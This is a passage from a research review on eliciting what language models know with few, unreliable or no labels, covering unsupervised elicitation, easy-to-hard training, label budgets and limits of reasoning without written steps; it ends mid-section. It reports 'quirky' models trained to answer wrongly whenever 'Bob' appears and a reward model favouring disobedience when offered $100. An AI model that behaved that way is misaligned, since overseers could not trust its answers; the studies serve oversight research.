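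The model surely represents whether a poem mentions the sun, and could probably have answered if asked. Nothing in the prompt linked mentioning the sun to quality, and a person given the same instructions would have failed too. In this case, salience depends on the prompt as well as on the model's knowledge. A few labelled pairs might have supplied the link.

Results on moral judgements also differ by concept. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to four base models. On everyday moral questions, such as whether someone clearly did wrong, ICM raised accuracy from 65% to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67% to 96% for Mistral 7B. On questions about which of two situations is more pleasant, which the dataset uses to test utilitarian reasoning, accuracy rose only from 52% to 60% for Llama and from 49% to 60% for Mistral.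 Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing outcomes. If so, the models may have lacked the ability to weigh outcomes, rather than a prominent representation of the concept.

### How much of this needed the algorithm?

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) found that much simpler methods could achieve most of these gains. The paper first tested few-shot prompts in which a random half of the examples were labeled "true" and the rest "false", so the labels carried no information about the right answers. These prompts still recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with a long prompt of correct labels. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within 1 percentage point of few-shot prompting with correct labels.

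The examples probably help by showing the model what the questions are about and what form the answer takes. For these tasks, that was nearly enough for the model to identify the intended concept. On GSM8K, though, accuracy with random labels levelled off at about 61%, while correct labels raised it to about 68%.

Shrivastava and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap by using the model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next, and by correcting predictions that contradicted each other. Together, these additions recovered 83% to 100% of the gap with prompting, and 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap with fine-tuning. Neither directly optimises the mutual predictability in ICM's score, though reusing predictions may increase it indirectly.

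Matching the results of training on correct labels also depended on using a small training set. The original experiments used about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained around 10 percentage points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or fell to 50% to 55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger training sets taught the model something new, which no method that relies on the model's own labels could do. They did not test ICM at this size.

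They also found two problems in the original set-up. The prompts ended with an unnecessary space, which made Llama models predict a number instead of a word and may have lowered their scores. On TruthfulQA, the rule for removing contradictions used the correct labels. It required all the wrong answers to a question to share one label, without specifying which. For example, London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong answers to a question about the largest European city that does not host a national government, so a model that confidently labelled London correctly would automatically get Rome and Moscow right too.

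Shrivastava and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 75% on author gender, 10 points higher than in the original paper, possibly because of a different prompt format. With a long prompt of correct labels, accuracy rose to about 78%. On these figures, the model could already do most of what ICM had seemed to draw out of it.

A replication attempt using the published code, with settings that the original authors had confirmed, failed to reproduce ICM's results on Alpaca or author gender. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On author gender, it reached about 65% and then slipped to about 60%. A developer without correct labels would not know when to stop the search. Other researchers told the replicators of similar problems.

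Other evidence supports ICM. One of the original authors replicated the findings with a different model and separate code, and a separate group, Alizadeh and colleagues, obtained large gains. The method seems able to work, but not reliably, and it needs a lot of computation. Labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end processors, while the simpler method labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

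### When another feature is more salient than the truth

The success of random labels suggests that these benchmarks are easy for unsupervised methods because no other feature competes strongly with the intended one. Canavan and colleagues built harder datasets to test this. They compared prompting methods, including simply reusing predictions, with CCS, PCA and a probe trained on easy labelled examples. All the methods had to judge statements without written reasoning.

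They first gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distracting feature to one of the two at random:

| Added feature | Typical effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with the solution's answer | A drop of more than 10 percentage points |
| The solution has extra or altered punctuation | A change of less than 5 points |
| The solution is in the past or future tense | A change of less than 2 points |

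Other datasets contained natural distractions. One consists of political statements that fact-checkers had assessed. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers followed political leaning, as intended. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. On comments from news sites, even when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods' answers followed toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness.

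These results extend those of Farquhar and colleagues, who tested only probes and mostly planted the competing features themselves. Here the competing feature, political leaning, is already part of the statements, and the failure also affects prompting and training on easy labels. This failure is harder to notice than one caused by a planted word such as "Banana", because a method that sorts statements by party could look like a mediocre fact-checker.

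#### Unbalanced training sets

Most benchmarks contain about as many true statements as false ones, but a developer looking for rare failures may have almost no examples of them. Canavan and colleagues tested the effect of such imbalance with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. They varied the share of safe sequences in the training set and measured how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

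When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method scored above 0.75 except the probe trained on easy examples, which never used these training sets and so could not be affected by their balance. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. The unsupervised methods did poorly even with balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, attributes this partly to features such as answer length.

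Imbalanced training data did not always hurt performance. On mathematics, CCS and PCA did as well as or better than they did with balanced data when every training solution was wrong, but significantly worse when every solution was right. The first result surprised the researchers, because subtracting the average activations should remove the information about truth when all the examples are wrong.

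#### Questions without a correct answer

A developer may also include questions that the model cannot answer, or that have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores on the answerable questions and uncertain scores on the rest. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions and measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. A share of 50% means a method's scores are spread as widely for opinions as for mathematics, while a share near 100% means it gives nearly all the opinions similar, middling scores.

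Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some that judged the mathematics well. CCS mainly separated mathematics from politics. The prompting method that reused its own predictions ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Its labels were consistent, so a developer who checked only for consistency would have had no reason for concern.

#### Two partial remedies

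Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the methods more robust. The first combined many probes, in the hope that at least some would track the truth. The second added easy labelled examples to unsupervised training, so that the labels could rule out irrelevant concepts. They also tried both together, giving more weight to the probes that did well on easy examples.

Combining PCA probes avoided the political distraction on the fact-checking task, but did not fix the problem with news comments. No variant worked reliably on all the datasets. The study did not test fine-tuning or training on a weak model's labels, and these methods might give different results. Weak labels can contain information about which concept the supervisor intends, even when many of them are wrong.

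### Does salience predict success?

Researchers often infer salience from the results it is supposed to explain. Canavan and colleagues suggest that a professor's opinion is more salient than punctuation, citing the greater damage it does as evidence. Wen and colleagues illustrate the need for salience with a task they designed to produce failure. If a concept counts as salient whenever a method finds it, the claim that methods find salient concepts is true by definition. In 2023, Burns and colleagues listed how to define salience well among their open questions.

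A measure of how prominently a model represents a concept must be available before training to predict the result. Zero-shot accuracy is a poor candidate, since Llama scored 48% zero-shot on judging GSM8K solutions and 77% after ICM. Probe accuracy does better in some settings, such as Yao and colleagues' experiments on weak supervision. But Farquhar and colleagues' supervised probes did well on the same reviews where the unsupervised ones failed, so probe accuracy for one concept is not enough, and a useful measure has to compare that concept with competing ones.

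Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, propose a more precise condition. They measure how many bits it takes to describe a full set of labels to the pretrained model, when the model predicts each label from the ones before it. For 1,000 yes/no questions, the correct labels take about 152 bits if the model gives each one a probability of 0.9, and 1,000 bits if it can only guess. Methods like ICM look for labels with a short description, so they should succeed when the correct labels have a shorter description than any others.

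Qiu and colleagues prove that a short description of the correct labels guarantees a minimum accuracy for a related method that also uses some labelled data. But the guarantee is weak. In the 152-bit example, guaranteeing 90% accuracy with 95% confidence would take about 62,000 labelled samples, and there are only 1,000 questions. Calculating the description length also requires knowing the correct labels.

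A shorter description does not always mean better answers. In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model repeatedly revised its answers to school mathematics problems to make them more predictable from one another. Average accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds, but the peak accuracy of individual runs averaged 46%, around halfway through. Early versions sometimes collapsed into answers that fitted together well but were wrong.

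Description length has predicted a network's choice between features in a simpler setting. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, assume that a network prefers the rule with the lowest total cost:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + number of examples × extra bits per label

The extra bits measure how far the rule's predictions fall short of the best possible ones. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 extra bits per label, while a complicated one takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.1. The complicated rule takes fewer bits in total only when there are more than 2,250 examples.

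Marty and colleagues tested this by training a network to sort images of handwritten digits into low and high. The digit's shape, its colour and a small watermark all gave clues to the answer. The features the network relied on changed with the amount of training data, in the order the calculations predicted. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites similar earlier work on language models by Lovering and colleagues, who could predict a feature's influence on a model's decisions from how easy it was to extract after pretraining and how much evidence fine-tuning provided for it.

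In weak supervision, this account says that a salient concept takes few bits to describe because pretraining has already supplied most of it. The supervisor's habits take more bits to describe but fit the weak labels better. The account therefore predicts that a student will start with the salient concept and move towards the supervisor's mistakes as the labels accumulate. Burns and colleagues saw this when large students became less accurate during training. Nobody has yet measured these description lengths for a large language model and used them to predict the outcome.

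Such a prediction would also require a list of concepts that might compete with the intended one. Marty and colleagues knew all the candidates because they had put them in the images. A developer can plant a few known distractions, such as a professor's opinion, and check whether the answers follow them, much as Farquhar and colleagues recommend for testing new methods. Passing this check would not rule out a competing feature the developer had not thought of. To rule out such a feature, the developer needs examples where it and the truth disagree, with labels reliable enough to show which one the model followed.

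## Are a few correct or easy labels better than many unreliable ones?

Reliable labels are hardest to get on hard questions, so a developer has to decide which labels to collect. A grader who often misjudges research proofs could mark a thousand of them anyway. The same grader could mark only textbook proofs, get nearly all of them right, and hope the model applies the same standard to research. Or the developer could pay a specialist to mark 50 research proofs correctly. The best choice depends on what each kind of label costs and on how well training on easy examples carries over to hard ones.

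### Training on easy questions

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave models correct answers to easy questions and tested them on hard ones. The four datasets were school science questions (ARC), high-school and college science and mathematics questions from the broad exam MMLU, trivia questions that require combining several facts (StrategyQA), and school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

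They measured difficulty in seven ways: school grade, expert rating, type of thinking required, question length, answer length, number of reasoning steps, and how badly smaller models did. These measures correlated only weakly with one another, but by nearly all of them, models did worse on harder questions.

The study's main score is the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained)

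All three accuracies are for the same strong model on hard test questions. If it scores 50% untrained, 58% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones, SGR is (58 − 50) / (60 − 50) = 80%. Like Uzunoğlu and colleagues' recovery score, SGR measures gains relative to the untrained model's accuracy.

For Llama 2 70B, prompted with eight or ten solved examples, SGR was between 70% and 100% on every dataset. The estimates vary greatly in precision, however:

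| Dataset | Measure of difficulty | SGR, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU | High school or college | 97% ± 59 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 79% ± 60 |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 72% ± 93 |

Only the ARC result is precise, and the model had little room to improve on ARC. Across all ARC questions, easy and hard, the model scored 86% untrained and 92% with solved examples.

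On GSM8K, the untrained model scored 5% across all questions and the prompted model scored 56%. The model could clearly do much of this mathematics already, and the examples mainly got it to write out a solution and finish with an answer. Easy problems can do this nearly as well as hard ones. Hase and colleagues argue that the examples do more than teach a format, because when they also tried trivially simple examples in the right format, accuracy on hard questions still varied with the difficulty of the examples. In their explanation, easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, in a way that hardly depends on difficulty.

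The advantage of easy labels grows when hard ones are expensive or unreliable. Hase and colleagues trained linear probes on 10 to 320 examples, assuming that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one. On the same budget, easy labels gave better results on hard questions more often than not. In a separate test on MMLU, they assumed that hard labels are wrong twice as often as easy ones. Easy labels were the better choice once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Error rates of that size are realistic, since experts correctly answer at most about 72% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA.

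SGR fell as the examples became easier relative to the test questions. On college science and mathematics questions, it was 97% with high-school examples, 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. Even the third-grade examples were surprisingly useful, but supervisors may recover less if their reliable examples are much easier than the work they need the model to do.

### Why hard chess puzzles did not benefit

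Burns and colleagues got a less encouraging result with chess. Each puzzle had an Elo rating, a measure of difficulty based on how often human players of different strengths solve it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4-family models on the correct moves for puzzles rated below a cutoff that varied from 800 to 1,300. Across all test puzzles, the fine-tuned models were more accurate on average than models without fine-tuning, but on puzzles rated above 2,000 they did no better or slightly worse.

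Both results can be true if most of the test puzzles are easy. Suppose 85% are rated below 2,000. If training raises accuracy on those from 50% to 60% and lowers it on the rest from 20% to 19%, average accuracy still rises from 45.5% to 53.9%. Models did often improve on puzzles harder than any they had trained on, up to ratings of 1,500 or more.

Several differences from the question-answering experiments could explain why the hardest puzzles did not benefit. These models already played good chess when prompted with the moves of a game, so training on easy puzzles had less ability to draw out. Hase and colleagues also used at most a few hundred examples, whereas Burns and colleagues used 50,000 puzzles for most cutoffs, enough to shift a model towards the kinds of moves that solve easy puzzles. A hard puzzle may also require looking further ahead, while a hard science question may require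 only a rarer fact. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

Burns and colleagues also tested easy labels on some of their language tasks. They defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that could answer it reliably, and trained students on correct labels up to various difficulty cutoffs. With the number of examples held fixed, including harder questions generally raised accuracy, so training only on easy questions can lower accuracy even when every label is correct. Large students trained only on easy questions still often did well, and small students got worse when the questions became too hard for them.

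### Easy for people or easy for models

A question that is easy for people can be hard for a model. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, therefore based difficulty entirely on the results of thousands of language models. They used a formula from educational testing that gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

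A model with ability 1 has an 88% chance of answering a question of difficulty −1 correctly, and a 12% chance if the difficulty is 3. Fitting the formula to all the results gives the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties. The researchers sorted six datasets by difficulty and divided each into ten equal groups. They then fine-tuned seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

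Most improvements were on groups close in difficulty to the training group. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest group did well on neighbouring groups, but its performance fell quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range. When the training and test questions differed greatly in difficulty, models sometimes did worse than before training, whether they had trained on the easier or the harder questions. On GSM8K, training on one difficulty level moderately helped Qwen models at other levels but mostly did not help Llama models.

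Kordi and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated how well training on easy questions carries over to hard ones. Those studies mostly used two or three levels of difficulty and relied on human measures of difficulty, which poorly predict how hard a question is for a model. The number of reasoning steps correlated at 0.49 with difficulty for models on GSM8K, but at −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. A "hard" test set chosen by school grade may therefore contain many questions that are easy for a model.

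The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. The models that Kordi and colleagues trained could already follow instructions, so they had less to learn about what kind of answer a question required. The comparison also leaves out models trained and tested on the same level, which SGR needs for its denominator. Without them, a small gain on hard questions could mean that training on easy questions failed to carry over, or that no training would have helped much. On ARC, for example, gains were near zero almost everywhere. Scores below the untrained model's are harder to explain by a lack of room for improvement, and they agree with the chess result.

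Human difficulty is still the relevant kind for a supervisor, because it determines which labels are reliable. If human and model difficulty are nearly unrelated, some questions that people can label correctly will be hard for models. A developer could select those questions, which would reduce the gap in difficulty for the model without requiring the supervisor to give unreliable labels.

### What easy examples leave open

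As described earlier, probes trained on correctly labelled easy examples sometimes follow a more prominent feature instead of the truth. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, looked for this problem in reward models they trained to choose the response that better follows an instruction. They built 69 pairs of training and test sets. In some pairs, the two sets differed greatly in subject, language or difficulty, while other pairs were designed to expose particular misunderstandings.

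LLaMA 30B generalized well to tasks very different from the ones it was trained on. After training on Python programming, it picked the better answer to questions about American history 84% of the time. After training on easy visual puzzles, it was 75% accurate on much harder ones. Averaged over all the large changes in task, its accuracy was 85% of what it reached when trained on the target task itself.

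On the pairs designed to expose misunderstandings, average accuracy was 53%, about as good as guessing. For instance, when an instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying it, the model often chose the disobedient response. It also tended to choose common human misconceptions over correct answers. On the test sets overall, it chose the right response 66% of the time, but its choices matched those of a simple rule, picking the response whose text is more predictable to the model, 70% of the time. Its good results on distant subjects therefore do not show that it had learned to judge whether a response follows instructions.

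Larger models did better on the large changes in subject and difficulty, but not on the tests for misunderstandings. The $100 examples were easy for people to judge, so a supervisor could have labelled some of them correctly, but would first have had to think of the problem.

#### Probing models that give wrong answers

If a model's outputs are unreliable, a developer can train a probe on easy questions and use it to read the model's knowledge on hard ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models trained to make systematic mistakes whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The same models answered correctly when the prompt contained "Alice". In the addition dataset, for example, the models accept a sum whose first digit is one too high when the prompt contains "Bob".

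The researchers made 96 of these models from eight base models and 12 datasets. They trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. To succeed, a probe has to work on harder questions while the model is giving wrong answers.

The best type of probe, trained on easy questions, scored 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The easy-trained probe thus closed about 75% of the gap between them. Training that wasn't limited to easy questions closed 89%, so the difference in difficulty lowered the score somewhat. The share of the gap closed also varied by subject, from 92% on whether a city is in the northern hemisphere to 40% on science questions.

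Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed whatever the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on easy questions as the best layer's probe. This method requires no labels for hard questions.

Training on easy examples alone also worked better than adding unlabeled hard ones. Contrast-consistent search, the method that looks for consistent answers to opposite statements, closed 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all questions, including Bob's. This was true even though the researchers used correct answers to determine which of the method's two outputs meant "true".

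These results are encouraging, but the models had learned their mistakes through brief fine-tuning, which mostly adjusted a small number of added parameters. On the models trained both ways, changing all the parameters lowered the best probe's recovery from 76% to 69%. A model that learned its errors during long training might represent the truth less clearly.

### Splitting a fixed budget

A developer can combine correct labels with unreliable ones. Mallen and Belrose studied how to divide a budget between correct labels at $1 each and labels from a small model, Qwen1.5 0.5B, at $0.10 each. The prices are arbitrary, since the labels that matter in practice may cost far more. The student, Llama 3 8B, trained on the small model's labels and then on the correct ones. Labels set aside to decide when to stop training also counted towards the budget.

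The table shows the best result at each budget, averaged over three datasets of reading comprehension and common sense. The label counts are approximate and based on the developer spending the whole budget.

| Budget | Best share of weak labels | What the budget buys | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 170 weak | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 650 weak | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 1,220 weak, 135 correct | 77% |
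| $1,025 | 30% | 420 weak, 980 correct | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 4,097 correct | 87% |

A developer with a very small budget should buy only weak labels, because the few dozen correct labels it could afford are too few to train on. With a medium budget, it should buy both kinds, since weak labels produce most of the student's improvement, but beyond a certain number they add little and correct labels become the better purchase. With a large budget, correct labels alone are enough.

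With a budget of $257, a mixture of nine weak labels for each correct one reached 77% accuracy. Ten labels in that ratio cost $1.90, so the budget buys about 135 correct labels and 1,200 weak ones. Spending it all on correct labels would buy 257 of them. The study's results at a higher price for weak labels, where buying only correct ones was also an option, imply that this would give at most 63% accuracy.

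The advantage over correct labels alone shrinks if the prompt helps the student understand the task. When the researchers put two examples with weak labels in every prompt and then fine-tuned as before, the best accuracy at $257 was still 77%, but correct labels alone now reached 73%. These averages vary by several points between runs, so the remaining difference may be noise. Accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the labels used for fine-tuning, but hardly at all on whether the examples in the prompt had correct or weak labels.

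Price also changes the best mixture. If weak labels cost $0.50 each, a developer with $1,025 should buy only correct labels. Reaching 70% takes about $65 when weak labels cost ten cents each, but $17 is enough when they cost one cent. Mixing mattered less when a larger model produced more accurate weak labels, because those labels did well on their own.

Mallen and Belrose always put the weak labels first, so their results do not show whether the order matters. A plausible reason for this order is that correct labels at the end can undo habits the student picked up from its supervisor, whereas weak labels at the end could reintroduce them. This order also lets a developer choose which correct labels to buy. When they bought labels for the questions on which the student was least certain after the weak stage, accuracy rose from 77% to 79% at $257, but choosing labels this way made no difference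 at $1,025.

More capable models need fewer labels, which favours a few correct labels over many unreliable ones. GPT-4o mini reached 92% on the MMLU task with ten correct examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service required, so the researchers could not find a budget at which weak labels were worth buying. But GPT-4o mini had already been extensively trained as an assistant, which may have made its ability on this kind of task particularly easy to draw out.

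#### Keeping only the most confident labels

Burns and colleagues tried discarding doubtful labels, keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor labeled most confidently. This helped their student models when about 60% of all the labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were. They saw the same pattern in language tasks and chess, even though the supervisor's confidence was a fairly good guide to whether its labels were right.

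Filtering unreliable labels by confidence leaves a smaller set of mostly easy ones, with the disadvantages of both few and easy examples. When 60% of the original labels are correct, the gain in reliability can outweigh the loss of harder examples, but at 80%, most of the discarded labels were correct. More selective methods, including the trust functions described earlier, have done better.

### Wrong solutions to hard problems

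The experiments with yes/no labels may understate how useful unreliable supervision can be, because a long solution with a wrong final answer may still contain many correct steps, while a wrong yes/no label contains nothing correct. In *Guiding Through Complexity*, He, Yin and Peng (2024) compared flawed solutions to hard mathematics problems with correct solutions to easier ones. They had GPT-4o mini break each hard problem into two or three simpler parts, so that both training sets covered the same material. They then replaced between 0% and 100% of the correct solutions in each set with wrong ones and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the resulting sets.

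Training on the hard problems gave better results than training on the simpler parts on all five tests, whatever the error rates. On MATH, training on hard problems with 90% wrong answers beat training on the simpler parts with 10% wrong answers by about 11 percentage points. Increasing the share of wrong answers also lowered scores less for the hard problems. Scores at the best and worst error rates differed by 4.6 points for the hard problems and 9.4 points for the simpler parts.

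The number of mistakes within each solution mattered more than the final answer. He and colleagues compared two models that each got about 90% of the hard problems wrong. Command-R's steps were wrong more often than GPT-4o mini's, and training on its solutions gave a MATH score 12 points lower. That score was also lower than the one from training on the simpler parts. Flawed solutions to hard problems are therefore not always the better choice, and the share of wrong final answers is not enough to tell when they are.

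This test is also less demanding than it sounds. GPT-4o, which wrote the wrong solutions to the hard problems, was much better at math than the 8-billion-parameter student, so it could have taught the student new methods. The solutions to hard problems also averaged 13 steps, against 6 for easy ones, so each example offered more to learn from.

Training on both the hard problems and their simpler parts worked better than training on the hard problems alone. On MATH and a set of SAT questions, the best of the three mixtures tested had 50% wrong answers on the hard problems and 10% on the simpler parts. Adding the simpler parts helped more than training twice as long on the hard problems or adding reworded copies of them. Like the budget experiments, this favours giving a model some supervision on tasks as hard as those it will have to do, along with more reliable supervision on easier ones.

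### Reasoning models trained on easy problems

Developers now train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer to each of the model's attempts. The supervisor no longer has to write a solution, but someone still has to know the right answer or have a way to check it. If that is possible only for easy problems, success on hard problems depends on whether the reasoning that works on easy ones carries over.

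Training on easy problems can improve results on hard ones when the hard problems are longer versions of the same task. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on procedures such as planning, using instances with at most 14 elements, and tested them on larger ones. Every training method except plain fine-tuning on given answers improved results on the larger instances. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, did best. Models had far more trouble when the same procedure was described in an unfamiliar form, and training then often gave no benefit or made performance worse.

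Other results favour training on hard problems. Kordi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pikus, Tiwari and Ye in which training with GRPO on only the hardest examples worked better than training on all of them. They also cite Sun and colleagues (2024), who found that training on easy problems did not always carry over to harder ones for models that write solutions, but could for reward models that judge solutions.

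A correct final answer can also hide bad reasoning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that the reasoning behind correct answers was worse on problems the model had rarely solved at the start. Reinforcement learning quickly improved the reasoning on problems the model could learn, but not on a group of "unlearnable" ones. Training only on easy, learnable problems did not improve the reasoning on that group either.

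Easy problems may also encourage the wrong habits. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained models on single problems and measured which internal features became stronger. Easy problems strengthened features for short arithmetic that leads straight to an answer. Problems of medium difficulty strengthened features for procedures such as expanding, substituting and simplifying, while hard problems strengthened features for wordy filler between steps. Training on a single problem is an extreme case, but the results suggest that the most useful problems may be ones a model can solve with some effort.

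*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for some of these conflicting results. It distinguishes how often a model solves a problem from whether the model can solve it at all within many attempts. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). Training can make the model solve such problems more often without enabling it to solve any new ones.

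The first experiment used a small network that had been trained on some handwritten digits much more often than others. Reinforcement learning on the common digits reduced the share of images that the network could classify correctly within several attempts. Training on the rare digits increased that share at first, but the network then got worse at classifying the common ones. Language models behaved similarly. When they were trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems, rewards rose mostly on the easy ones. Training on hard problems did more to extend the range of problems the models could solve, but prolonged training on them reduced performance on easy problems.

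Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to how closely the trained models stay to what they learned in pretraining. If they are right, easy problems work well for making a model use a skill more reliably, which is what elicitation requires, but less well for skills the model has only in rudimentary form. For those, a developer needs trustworthy answers to at least some hard problems, and enough easy ones to notice if the model starts to forget how to solve them.

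## What can a model do without writing out its reasoning, and how does that limit elicitation?

Most of the experiments described so far required the model to answer immediately, with a label, a letter or a chess move. Current reasoning models normally write hundreds or thousands of words before they answer. Without this written reasoning, known as a chain of thought, a model cannot solve some problems, however good its training labels are.

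### One forward pass

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces each new token by running the text through its layers once, which is called a forward pass. At each layer, every position in the text combines its own activations with those of earlier positions, all taken from the previous layer's output. Llama 3.1 8B, which appears in several of the experiments above, has 32 layers. A result that first appears at layer 20 can only feed into layers 21 to 32, so the number of layers limits how many steps can depend on one another in a single pass. Independent steps are much less constrained, because a single layer can carry out many of them at once.

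Take (17 × 24) + (13 × 19):

| Round | Steps that can run side by side |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 13 × 10 = 130, 13 × 9 = 117 |
| 2 | 340 + 68 = 408, 130 + 117 = 247 |
| 3 | 408 + 247 = 655 |

These seven calculations take only three rounds. The expression ((17 × 24) + 13) × 19 also consists of two multiplications and one addition, but it takes five rounds because the second multiplication cannot begin until the sum is known. The rounds produce 340 and 68, then 408, then 421, then 4,210 and 3,789, and finally 7,999. A model may do arithmetic differently, and one round may take several layers, but each further level of nesting adds steps that cannot begin until earlier ones finish.

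Writing removes this constraint. If the model writes "408", that token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, where all 32 layers can work on it.

### What written steps add

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows which problems a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can solve with a given number of written steps. The number of steps is a function of the problem's length, n.

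| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most the problems in L, which a computer can solve with very little memory |
| About n | At least everything a finite-state machine can do |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time |

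The circuits in the first row can count, which is enough to solve some long problems. For example, knowing whether a light is on after many flips of its switch only requires knowing whether the number of flips is odd or even. Following a ball hidden under one of five cups is harder because the order of the swaps matters. A finite-state machine can follow the ball by updating its position after each swap, and a transformer can do the same if it writes the position each time. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer can follow the ball through arbitrarily long sequences of swaps in a single pass.

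These theorems are about problems that keep growing while the model stays the same size. They do not rule out a large enough network handling ten swaps, or any other fixed number, in a single pass. The results for n steps or more also assume a slightly idealised architecture. They show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may never find them.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, extend this approach to already trained models. They define a task's one-pass limit, or ceiling, as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth computation can reach on it. They prove that a model's accuracy cannot stay above this limit if its chain of thought is replaced with text that does not depend on the original.

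One of their test tasks resembles the cups. The model must work out which of 60 possible orientations an object ends up in after a series of rotations. For long series, a model working in one pass can do no better than guessing, which is right 1.7% of the time. Small transformers that wrote down the result after every rotation were always right, even with 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer did not teach models to do the task in a single pass. Models trained this way scored 71% to 80% with their chain of thought but did no better than guessing without it.

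The researchers also trained networks to do the task without a chain of thought, giving them the correct running result at every position. Two-layer networks stayed accurate for about 8 rotations, four-layer networks for about 30, and eight-layer networks for about 110.

Models do not always learn to do everything their depth allows. Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters attempted a plain-language version of the rotation task. With only four rotations, none scored above 3% without a chain of thought, while the largest scored 62% with a chain of thought. This version also requires looking up each rotation in the prompt, but a two-layer network can handle eight rotations, so depth is unlikely to be the main obstacle. More probably, the Qwen3 models did not learn during training to do this task in one pass.

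The one-pass limit on ordinary mathematics is unknown, so He and colleagues measured how much accuracy four open reasoning models lost without their chains of thought. On MATH-500's competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%, with the largest model scoring highest. On the harder 2024 AIME, Qwen3-32B lost 82 points. These results may understate what the models can do in one pass, because the models had learned to reason at length and were not used to answering without doing so.

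The content of the chain mattered, though. When Qwen3-32B kept only the first half of its chain on the AIME problems, it got 33% right, and that half stated the answer in 38% of cases. Shuffling the sentences of a complete chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the model could still find the sentence containing the answer.

### Combining facts from memory

Questions that require several facts in sequence test the same limit with knowledge instead of arithmetic. "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" is a two-hop question. The model has to recall first that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon.

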